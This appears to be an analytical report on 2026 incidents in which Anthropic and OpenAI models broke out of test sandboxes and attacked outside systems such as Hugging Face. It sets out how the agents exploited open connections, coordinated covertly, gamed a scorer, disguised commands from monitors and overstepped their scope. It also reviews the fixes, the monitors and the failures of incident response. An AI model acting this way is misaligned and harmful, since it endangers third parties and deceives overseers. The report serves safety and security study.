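In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It relied heavily for this assessment on the models' chains of thought, which often described the real internet as a simulation. By the end of August, it attributed the incidents to one failure of operational security and two alignment failures: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September, it published the experiments behind this diagnosis and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed.

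There was more than one operational failure. The connection was open and nobody verified it. There was no live monitoring, the prompts set no boundaries, and in one test the command for giving up was broken. A security engineer would look for the open connection but wouldn't normally check whether an exercise still had a solution, which also matters. Researchers reran the internal research model from the moment it discovered that its target was gone and gave it a way to end the task without penalty. It gave up within four turns every time.

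Of the two alignment failures, recklessness has the stronger evidence. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to publishing the malicious software, and altered the preceding output to make the internet look more real. The change raised the share of reruns in which the model noted that its target might be real from about 11% to about 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the change. When it was told outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, it stopped publishing by that route, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

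AISI's case supports this finding, because some of its agents exceeded the scope of the test even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. But AISI could not determine to what extent the agents believed the scenario was fictional, and it had not explicitly told them to stay off real systems.

The evidence for motivated reasoning is strong in two of Anthropic's four incidents. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from its run one at a time, and the copies classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the run, the model clearly reached that conclusion in its chain of thought at only about 1% of steps. The gap was smaller for the internal research model, 66% against 31%, while it was actively testing whether the internet was real.

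Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers inserted a notice that access was not permitted, the share of reruns in which the model interacted with the company's system fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining interactions involved only reading. A firmer note from the operator reduced the share to zero. The early Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated and tried eight times to abandon the task. Anthropic has studied that incident in less depth.

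It is harder to establish whether Mythos 5 was sincere. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers described the question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. Tools for reading its internal signals gave weak evidence of doubts it had not written down, but these tools can produce false explanations. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

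The experiments also weakened the evidence that more advanced models might behave better. In July, Anthropic had noted that the newest of the three models then under review was the one that stopped by itself. When researchers reran that model from the same point, it backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic's division is therefore useful for assigning repairs but less convincing as an account of separate causes. Sealing the environments would have prevented all four break-ins. But models given the same kind of open connection made different mistakes, and small changes to their instructions greatly changed what they did. Evaluators write those instructions, and Anthropic acknowledged in August that the set-up of the tests had contributed to the models' behaviour. It cited the false statement about internet access and the fictional target that shared its name with a real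 website.

Anthropic is also judging its own models, using other AI models for much of the grading. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to ask what "motives" lay behind such behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. It also wants independent researchers to do this work, or at least review it. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

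### Repairs to the test environments

Anthropic paused cyber evaluations of unreleased models by outside parties, and briefly its own, while it made repairs. It moved its high-risk hacking tests to stronger isolation and used unreleased models to look for ways out. It also searched recent internal tests for escapes and found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox. Like Irregular, though, Anthropic had left gaps. Models had exploited various configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a compromise of outside systems.

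The main addition was the real-time monitor, a classifier that stops escape attempts. In later checks against the incidents, it reliably caught the behaviour. Anthropic's older offline monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. But removing reasoning everywhere would be a mistake, because the monitor caught the internal research model only when that model's reasoning was included.

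Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it says it also follows. Anthropic does not assign the checks to particular teams, so the last column below is a suggestion about who has the right skills.

| Practice | Problem it addresses | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| No internet by default, with the configuration verified before every evaluation | Connections nobody knew were open | Security |
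| A supervised attempt by the model to escape, before the real runs begin | Unknown weaknesses in the sandbox | Security and evaluators |
| Confirmation that the task can be solved | Dead targets and impossible tasks | Evaluators |
| A statement in every prompt of what the model may and may not touch | Missing or misleading boundaries | Evaluators and alignment |
| Live monitoring of reasoning, actions and network traffic | Hours of unobserved activity | Security and alignment |

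Under the practice on prompts, evaluators should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if somebody has misconfigured the network, whereas the old wording becomes false and gives the model a reason to think that whatever it reaches is fake.

Instructions may become less effective over a long run. In reruns of Mythos 5, a reminder to stay within scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The model was already carrying out its plan in those reruns, so an instruction at the start of a test might work better. Even so, it would be unwise to rely on a one-sentence instruction for 34 hours.

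AISI is also building live monitoring that can block an action and finer network controls for its hacking exercises. Its staff will now have to justify internet access each time instead of receiving it by default. Anthropic still allows tests that need the internet, but it will first work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its assigned scope.

Stronger isolation limits what alignment researchers can learn from tests. Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a simulation, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of its surroundings was fake. A sealed test is safe partly because nothing in it is real, so it cannot fully show what a model would do if it wrongly believed that part of the outside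 world was fake.

### Flawed training environments

A poorly isolated test endangers outsiders while it runs. A flawed training environment, such as one with tasks that a model can't complete without cheating, can do lasting damage because the model may carry the habits it learns there into other work.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than it could vet them. Automated checks flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide each case, and faults began to appear faster than the company fixed them. Anthropic also traced several cases of accidental training on the chain of thought to configuration mistakes in the same system.

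In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. The quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the underlying system and wrote a common specification for environments and their rewards. Meanwhile, the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it, and every repaired environment needed a new certification before it could return to training. Over 10% of the environments in use had problems, ranging from rewards that a model could cheat to tasks that didn't work.

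The real proportion may have been higher, because the automated checks missed some flaws and human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags. Anthropic does not explain why the reviewers made these mistakes, but a growing queue gives people a reason to clear cases quickly. Security analysts also wrongly dismiss alarms when they see too many.

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending manual review or a better classifier.

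Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early environments that gave the model an impossible task and rewarded it for accepting failure, and another version without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version. It is now reasonably confident that leaving the environments out was a mistake, and says doing so probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

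A later comparison supports this view. Researchers trained another version of Mythos 5 from the same half-trained copy, using a wider set of such environments. It averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The choice had looked like an ordinary trade-off between alignment and usability, and nothing suggested that a security team should be involved.

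The experiment with 80 hackable environments tested a more direct link between training and intrusion. The environments came from Anthropic's own production training. In some, monitoring had caught a model cheating during at least one real run, and in the others a quality review had found that cheating was possible. Researchers trained an Opus-class model on these environments and tested it in scenarios that drew on the summer's incidents. Another AI model simulated the response to every command, so no real systems were at risk.

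Besides attacking simulated systems, the trained model was willing to tamper with its own reward, advise on building a bioweapon to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly try to get around monitoring. Before this training, the same model did nothing as severe. This comparison is the strongest part of the design because the added training is the obvious difference between the two versions.

In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to cheat attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs. The researchers kept the hacking easy so that the result would measure willingness rather than skill. None of the eight production models they tested attacked the company.

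These results show that flawed environments can make a model willing to attack other systems, but not that such environments caused the real break-ins. The model's exposure to flaws in the experiment was concentrated, since every added environment was hackable, and Anthropic only hypothesizes that remaining flaws were partly responsible for the break-ins. The experiment also explains recklessness better than it explains motivated reasoning. Mild forms of motivated reasoning appeared during Mythos 5's training but did not become more common as training went on, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

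Other developers' models also show the underlying habit. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it forms a view of its grader and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. It reports that partly trained versions of several leading models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, without special prompting.

Mythos 5 was one of the eight models that never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but it had already broken into a real company's database. A model's good behavior in one simulation is therefore weak grounds for relaxing security around the next test.

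## When an alarm could belong to either team: OpenAI and Hugging Face

In the seven weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble at least three times. Each time, the agents kept running or were running again within days. Part of the difficulty was that some of these agents were taking a hacking test. An agent scanning a network could be an intruder's tool, a misaligned model or a model doing what the test required. A security analyst, an alignment researcher and an evaluator could each have thought the alarm was someone else's responsibility.

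The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, a model must exploit a software flaw to capture a hidden flag. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes without internet access and turned off the usual safeguards. The agents could still fetch software packages from a server inside OpenAI's research network, and they learned to use that server to leave one another messages and reach the internet. From 11 to 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

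### The signals and the responses

A response to an incident can fail at four points: detection (nobody notices the problem), interpretation (people notice it but misjudge it), escalation (the people who need to know are not told), and authority (nobody with the power to stop the activity does so). The table applies these categories to the events in OpenAI's technical report. The last column is a judgement, because OpenAI explains few of its staff's decisions.

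| Date (2026) | Signal | Who saw it | What they did | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board; forbidden internet access | An internal team, which OpenAI has not named | OpenAI describes no response | Escalation, probably |
| 27 June | Security alert about scanning inside the research network | On-call responders | Traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop | Interpretation, perhaps authority |
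| 5 July | Administrator-level compromise of the package server | Incident responders | Took the server offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt it | Escalation of what others already knew |
| 7 July | No new alarm | OpenAI does not say who approved the restart | Resumed the cyber evaluations | Interpretation and authority |
| 11–13 July | The intrusion itself | Hugging Face | OpenAI took no action | Detection at OpenAI |
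| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI, as a customer | Asked whether its own data was affected | Interpretation |
| 19 July | Security alert about unusual account activity | Incident responders | Began stopping runs five and a half hours later | Speed of interpretation or authority |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI | Responders at both companies | Connected the two cases and blocked the test | Nothing obvious |

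The break-in itself was the only stage at which OpenAI's detection clearly failed. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post from the same day says they "should have".

### A sighting in late May

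Agents got onto the internet through the package server on 26 May, during training rather than testing. The internal team made its observations around the same time, and it may have told the wrong people or nobody. Models cheat in training often enough that researchers might have treated this as another case of cheating to patch. But the forbidden connection also exposed a security flaw in the network, which security staff would want to fix regardless of why the model used it.

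The same day, agents doing unrelated work used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July break-in, and it has not said whether anyone noticed at the time.

An early report would have helped alignment researchers too. The July attack was led by an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, and its training overlapped with the period when the message board existed. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data with one another, became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to this model. So by July the problem was partly in the model, and repairing a server could not fix that part.

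### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the package server. A security tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the server both to exchange messages and as a route through the network. These findings make it harder to understand why the on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

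The hacking test behind the alert may have seemed to explain it, since an analyst who traces an alarm to the company's own red team can usually close the case. But ExploitGym asked each agent to attack its own assigned target, not OpenAI's shared server, and the agents were supposed to work alone. An evaluator could have pointed out that the server was off limits, and an alignment researcher might have worried more that separate agents were cooperating without permission.

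OpenAI does not say whether the on-call staff asked either of them. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The complaint is strongest here, because the case might have ended on 27 June if somebody had decided differently.

The word "advised" also leaves it unclear who made the decision, after which the agents kept their access for another eight days. If the on-call staff could stop the run themselves, they misjudged the risk. If the run belonged to a research team that could reject their advice, the on-call staff's lack of authority also contributed to the problem.

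### Repair and restart, 5 to 7 July

OpenAI learned of the compromise because the agents used the package server so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. Responders opened a security incident the next day and found an unauthorised administrator account. Their response would have been competent against a human intruder. They preserved the server's storage for investigators, removed the shared credential from new research work, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the server software's maker.

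The leaders in charge did not know about the message board, even though the 27 June responders had identified it after a security tool raised an alert. The finding seems to have been lost in the company's alert handling, or between the people who investigated alerts and the leaders above them. Giving security and alignment a shared manager would not have fixed this, but a case file that the next responder had to read might have.

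The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Security staff had closed the way in that they knew about, and rebuilding the server had incidentally wiped the message board. According to the technical report, the new server was online early on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it just after midnight on 8 July. By that afternoon they had a new message board. OpenAI's blog post, however, dates the finished rebuild to 8 July.

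Nobody had changed the tasks, which were a large part of the agents' motive. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On these figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents used the board more often when they had more room to reason.

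Evaluators could have withheld the unsolved tasks or given agents an acceptable way to give up. Neither step would have secured the server, and some agents might have attacked it anyway. But both were easy precautions that people were unlikely to think of if they treated the incident as a purely technical break-in and didn't ask why the agents had tried to get administrator access.

### The break-in and the alert of 19 July

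Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident* reports that Hugging Face's security team used an AI system to pick out unusual activity from the daily noise. The team then tried to analyse its logs with leading commercial models, but the requests contained real attack commands, so filters that safeguards teams had built to stop hackers blocked them and slowed the team down.

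Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only to ask whether the attack had exposed OpenAI's data. Someone who knew about the message board, the forbidden internet access and the repository that agents had created in May might have asked whether OpenAI's own agents were behind the attack. Hugging Face also had a clue, because its investigation turned up the address of OpenAI's package server.

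OpenAI's next alarm came from activity on its own network. The agents had gone back to attacking OpenAI's research systems, and on 19 July a security tool flagged unusual use of accounts connected to the package server. The technical report gives times for what followed, in UTC:

- 12:03: the tool raises the alert
- 14:43: agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool
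- 15:59: agents take full control of a machine outside their sandbox
- 17:34: an agent captures the flag for its task
- 17:37: responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs

A delay of five and a half hours is not unusual for an investigation that starts with an ambiguous alert, but it was too long for these agents, which went from reading secrets to controlling the underlying machine in little over an hour. The theft of the sensor credentials also shows the risk of relying on security tools alone, because an intruder who controls the sensors may be able to suppress later alerts. OpenAI does not report that the agents tried to do this.

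Once responders looked outside the company, they connected the two cases within a day. They found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

Shutting the model down took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving its family of models had stopped, and on 25 July OpenAI halted the remaining training and use of the model itself. But on 29 July, it found and shut down another version from the same family that was still in light use. Staff with permission to stop a model also need a complete list of where it is running.

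### Warnings that reached executives

Poor communication between teams cannot explain everything, because some warnings reportedly reached people who could act. In Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a republished New York Times article, two employees describe emailing top executives months before the break-in because they worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. The Times saw the messages, but readers cannot see the full exchange.

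OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race* summarises a separate press report with a similar claim. Some people quoted in that report say that, after earlier tests in which models escaped their environments, OpenAI was warned that its training approach could lead to a hacking incident. These sources are anonymous and some may have grievances, but their concerns cover both security and alignment, since the emails were about monitoring and the other warnings were about training.

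According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Times article, employees also told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, make many of the daily decisions on security. If this is accurate, a security warning did not have to pass through many people to reach the top of the company. In the same summary, an OpenAI spokesperson replies that the company takes every security report seriously and has dedicated channels for them.

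On this evidence, escalation reached the people with authority at least once, and they put the schedule first. A clearer procedure would do less to correct that fault than the one that led to the lost finding of 27 June. More of the internal record may become public, because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and other states' attorneys general have asked it to preserve documents.

### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

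OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym from 7 July. The researchers found that roughly 1,200 of these agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

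The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within about four hours of setting up the board, they had figured out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They then convinced themselves that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in.

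A security investigation that looked only at what the agents took would probably have missed this. The explanation came from the agents' reasoning and messages, and it suggests different fixes, such as clearer scoring, solvable tasks and training that rewards a model for stopping. The reviewers also found that agents rarely seemed interested in deceiving people, as opposed to the scorer. This is a mildly encouraging sign that reading transcripts could help catch future incidents.

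The review was limited. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and worked mostly from about 1,300 transcripts. Nearly all of these dated from 7 to 13 July, so they covered neither the training in May and June nor the attack on OpenAI's own systems. The transcripts were so long that the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small share of the activity under review.

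OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The reviewers point out some redactions and say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth around $400,000. They also admit that, while drafting, they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They stand by their findings, and their openness about this pressure is a point in their favour.

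The review's scope is the most important limit on understanding how the teams worked together. In a shorter account of the review, Greenblatt lists subjects it did not cover, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The security company CrowdStrike also checked key findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI and its lawyers. The public therefore has independent evidence about what the agents thought on 11 July but not about what the on-call staff thought on 27 June.

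Outsiders still disagree about what kind of failure this was. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) gives a security engineer's reading, in which OpenAI isolated the agents from one another but let them all reach one shared, connected server. Horatau calls this a classic mistake and notes that designers of modern sandboxes assume someone will eventually break out. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI already treats the problem as mostly mundane when it is not.

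Both have a point. Better isolation would probably have prevented the break-in, but it would have left OpenAI with a model that attacks whatever it can reach when it gets stuck. The response to an incident should not depend on first deciding whether it belongs to security or alignment. Specialists with hundreds of pages of evidence could not agree on this weeks afterwards, so an on-call engineer has little chance of settling it during the night.

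### OpenAI's new protocol

OpenAI now accepts that some agent behaviour does not fit neatly into its categories for safety and security incidents. It is adding a protocol for misalignment to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. In August 2026, it described most of this as work it planned to do.

| Part of the protocol | What OpenAI says it will define | When it might have helped |
|---|---|---|
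| Severity triggers | Which model behaviours and security signals require escalation, and what response each level requires | Late May and 27 June |
| Escalation | How automated alerts and employees' reports reach the right people | Late May and 5 July |
| Named responders | Which security, safety and other teams must take part | 27 June |
| Decision rights | Who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart | 27 June and 7 July |

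The proposed triggers closely fit the summer's events. They include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs, and attempts to defeat outside companies' security. The message board alone should have required escalation under such a list in May, before anyone had worked out whether it was dangerous. A list drawn from one incident may miss the next one, which is a reason to let staff escalate behaviour they cannot explain.

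By mid-August, OpenAI was already using a rule on when to pause. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI's monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, and they may also end the experiment. OpenAI is working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

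The rule shifts the burden of proof to those who want a run to continue. On 27 June the run continued because the responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, uncertainty is itself a reason to pause, so not knowing delays OpenAI's research instead of putting a company like Hugging Face at risk.

On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. Even if the page had taken another 30 minutes to go out, the pause would have come about an hour and 40 minutes before they did so. This assumes responders would have known what to pause. They connected the alert to ExploitGym only later, and OpenAI is still developing tools that let responders halt runs by type of work, agent or task.

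It is less certain that the rule would have changed the outcome on 27 June. The alert was correct, since agents were scanning the network, but an analyst could still have called it a false positive because the scanning was part of an approved hacking test. OpenAI should specify that approval for a test covers only the targets assigned to the agents, and that an alert stays open until an evaluator has confirmed that the agents kept to those targets.

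A 30-minute limit also gives tired staff a reason to dismiss alerts, especially just before a release, since a dismissal lets the run continue. The published rule does not mention later review of dismissed alerts. OpenAI also has not published who may overrule a pause or approve a restart, although the restart of 7 July was among its most damaging decisions. The company reports that its safety governance processes, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee, have reviewed the repairs.

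### Would an earlier page have stopped the agents?

OpenAI estimates that its August monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. That page would have followed three earlier warnings. The late-May sighting came more than six weeks before the breach, the June alert two weeks before, and the discovery of the compromised server six days before. The page would have prevented the break-in only if staff had treated it differently from those warnings.

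They might have, because a page from a transcript monitor can show what the agent is trying to do, whereas the June alert showed only network traffic. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." That is hard to mistake for a normal part of the test. The page would also have gone to both researchers and security staff, and the 30-minute rule would have required a pause if they could not agree on what was happening. The rule probably adds more than the extra warning time does.

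The estimate is hard to check. OpenAI made it with hindsight, and METR and Redwood could not test it because safeguards were outside their scope. OpenAI has not said how many other times the monitor would have paged staff that week. If it had wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 agents in a test of 20,000, staff would have had 20 false alarms as well as the real one, all from agents whose job was to hack something. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, its documentation for a similar monitor it offers customers, warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

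Agents may also interfere with what a monitor reads. The outside reviewers found that in more than 7% of the transcripts they studied, agents had run one command but made it look as if they had run another. All the cases they saw were small and easy to notice. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately receive. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's logs contain more than the reviewers' transcripts did, but neither OpenAI nor the reviewers explain the difference.

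According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*, AI systems at OpenAI sort almost all initial security alerts before human analysts see them, while people remain responsible for high-impact decisions. Automated sorting is sensible given the number of alerts, but a system that learned from past cases could repeat the mistake of 27 June and mark a real attack as an approved test.

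A page sent 25 hours before the Hugging Face breach would have come too late to prevent an earlier break-in. On 9 July, almost two days before they breached Hugging Face, the agents broke into an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing service, was running there. By the time of the page, the agents would also have been on the internet for about two days.

OpenAI could test the whole chain with an unannounced drill. It could send on-call staff an alert modelled on the one from 27 June, with the details changed, and mix it with harmless alerts from approved tests. OpenAI could then measure how long staff took to pause the run, whether they called in an evaluator and an alignment researcher, and how many harmless runs they stopped.

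## Confidentiality rules and the access that alignment research needs

To judge an alert like OpenAI's of 27 June, an alignment researcher would want to read what the agents had written and test the model behind them. Security staff try to limit how many people can do either. They usually let employees open only what their current task requires. Alignment researchers often cannot say in advance what they will need, because they are looking for behaviour nobody predicted.

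Alignment teams' findings also need outside checks, since a company has an interest in reporting that its models behave well. Outsiders cannot test those findings without seeing some of the material that the security team protects.

| Material | Why researchers or reviewers need it | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, including partly trained copies | Compare a model before and after a stage of training | Run the model without restrictions |
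| Transcripts and chains of thought | Find rare misbehaviour and its causes | Collect passwords and code, or train a rival model |
| Training methods | Work out which reward taught a bad habit | Save years of research |
| Descriptions of monitors | Check whether a misaligned model could evade them | Plan an attack that the monitors miss |

### A store of chains of thought

If a developer keeps every chain of thought its agents produce in one searchable store, alignment researchers who discover a new kind of cheating can look for earlier cases and find out when it began. Developers may need these records months later. Anthropic did not discover its January break-in until August, and if it had deleted transcripts after 90 days, the evidence would have been gone by then.

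The same store would attract thieves. An agent's reasoning repeats parts of whatever the agent is working on, which may include a password, unreleased code or an employee's private question. A rival could also train its own model on the reasoning. If the store also held the monitors' verdicts, an attacker or a misaligned agent with access could learn which deceptions had gone unnoticed. The security team would have to guard the store almost as carefully as the weights, which is harder because the store is useful only if people read it.

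Giving many people access to a small part of the store can be safer than giving a few people access to all of it. Suppose each account has a 0.5% chance per year of being stolen or misused. If 20 people can each open the whole store, the chance of at least one such case in a year is about 10%, and the expected loss is 10% of the store a year. If 200 people can each open only 1% of the store, the chance rises to 63%, but the expected loss falls to 1% of the store a year.

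The damage doesn't always grow with the amount of data copied. One working password can do more harm than a million routine transcripts, so the company should remove credentials before storing any records. Researchers who study rare behaviour need to search all the records. They could run a search inside the store and receive only the matching passages, while security staff watched for unusually large requests.

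In May 2026, Anthropic decided not to set a public goal for data retention, but reported that it had begun a major project to improve how it retains data from certain future models, for safety reasons. Its planned central records of AI development will raise the same questions about access.

### What security staff are guarding against

An arrest in October 2026 helps explain why security staff resist broad access. On 9 October police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The Chinese outlet Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. Whatever the court decides, network controls cannot stop this kind of threat, because an insider can steal a method by recording a conversation, without opening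 a file.

In the other case, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations, as eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026). The companies disagree about the rest. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

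Internal messages also matter to alignment research, because Anthropic's researchers use Slack to report strange behaviour that their monitors have found. An intruder who can read those messages may learn about weaknesses the company has not yet fixed.

Attackers also target outside reviewers, so a developer that shares its secrets with one has to trust the reviewer's defences as well as its own. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it treated both as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

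### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. OpenAI's first statement accused the three of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (quoted in Forlini 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

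A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, and each described the dismissal on social media.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies as they then stood |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company intellectual property, removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
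| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the accidental opening within minutes |

OpenAI denied that it had punished the three employees for their views. It said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The Associated Press reported that the company also said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI added that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests that the work with METR was part of the complaint, although OpenAI did not link the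 dismissals to METR in its answers to Fortune.

The main disagreement is about what the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear. Korbak, Wang and Balesni reply in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was still developing its policies during it. Both descriptions could be accurate if the violations concerned other rules, such as ordinary ones on documents. Settling this would require comparing the text and date of each policy with what the researchers sent, and OpenAI has published neither.

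The company may have fair reasons for saying little, since a detailed account could repeat the confidential information or expose former employees to further accusations. But if Korbak's description of his dismissal is right, the company also withheld the details from the researchers themselves, which these reasons do not explain.

Wang's case should be the easiest to check, because mail logs and IT requests would show when she asked for her access to be removed and when she reported the mistake. If her account is accurate, OpenAI failed at a basic part of access control by not withdrawing her permission when the task ended. A security team would still have reason to investigate the email. Whether dismissal was proportionate depends on the other violations OpenAI alleges.

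The Information had published an article on 1 September about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that might make its reasoning harder to monitor. The three deny leaking the story and point out that the leak harmed their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such techniques. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. OpenAI has not explained who conducted the investigation or whether anyone outside the researchers' chain of command reviewed the decision.

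Korbak and colleagues recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning, and write down how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations. The last one most directly affects security and alignment teams. If researchers do not know what they may share, the cautious ones will stop answering reviewers' questions, and others will rely on their own judgement and may disclose too much.

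One workable rule is to assign each outside review an alignment researcher who knows what the reviewers need and a security specialist who knows what must stay confidential. The two would agree in advance on what staff can share freely, and decide on anything else within a day. They would record each decision in writing, which would protect the company from leaks and protect the researcher if the company later changed its mind.

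### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had a similar dispute two years earlier. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, left in spring 2024, and Fortune (2024) wrote that the company had reportedly fired him for leaking information.

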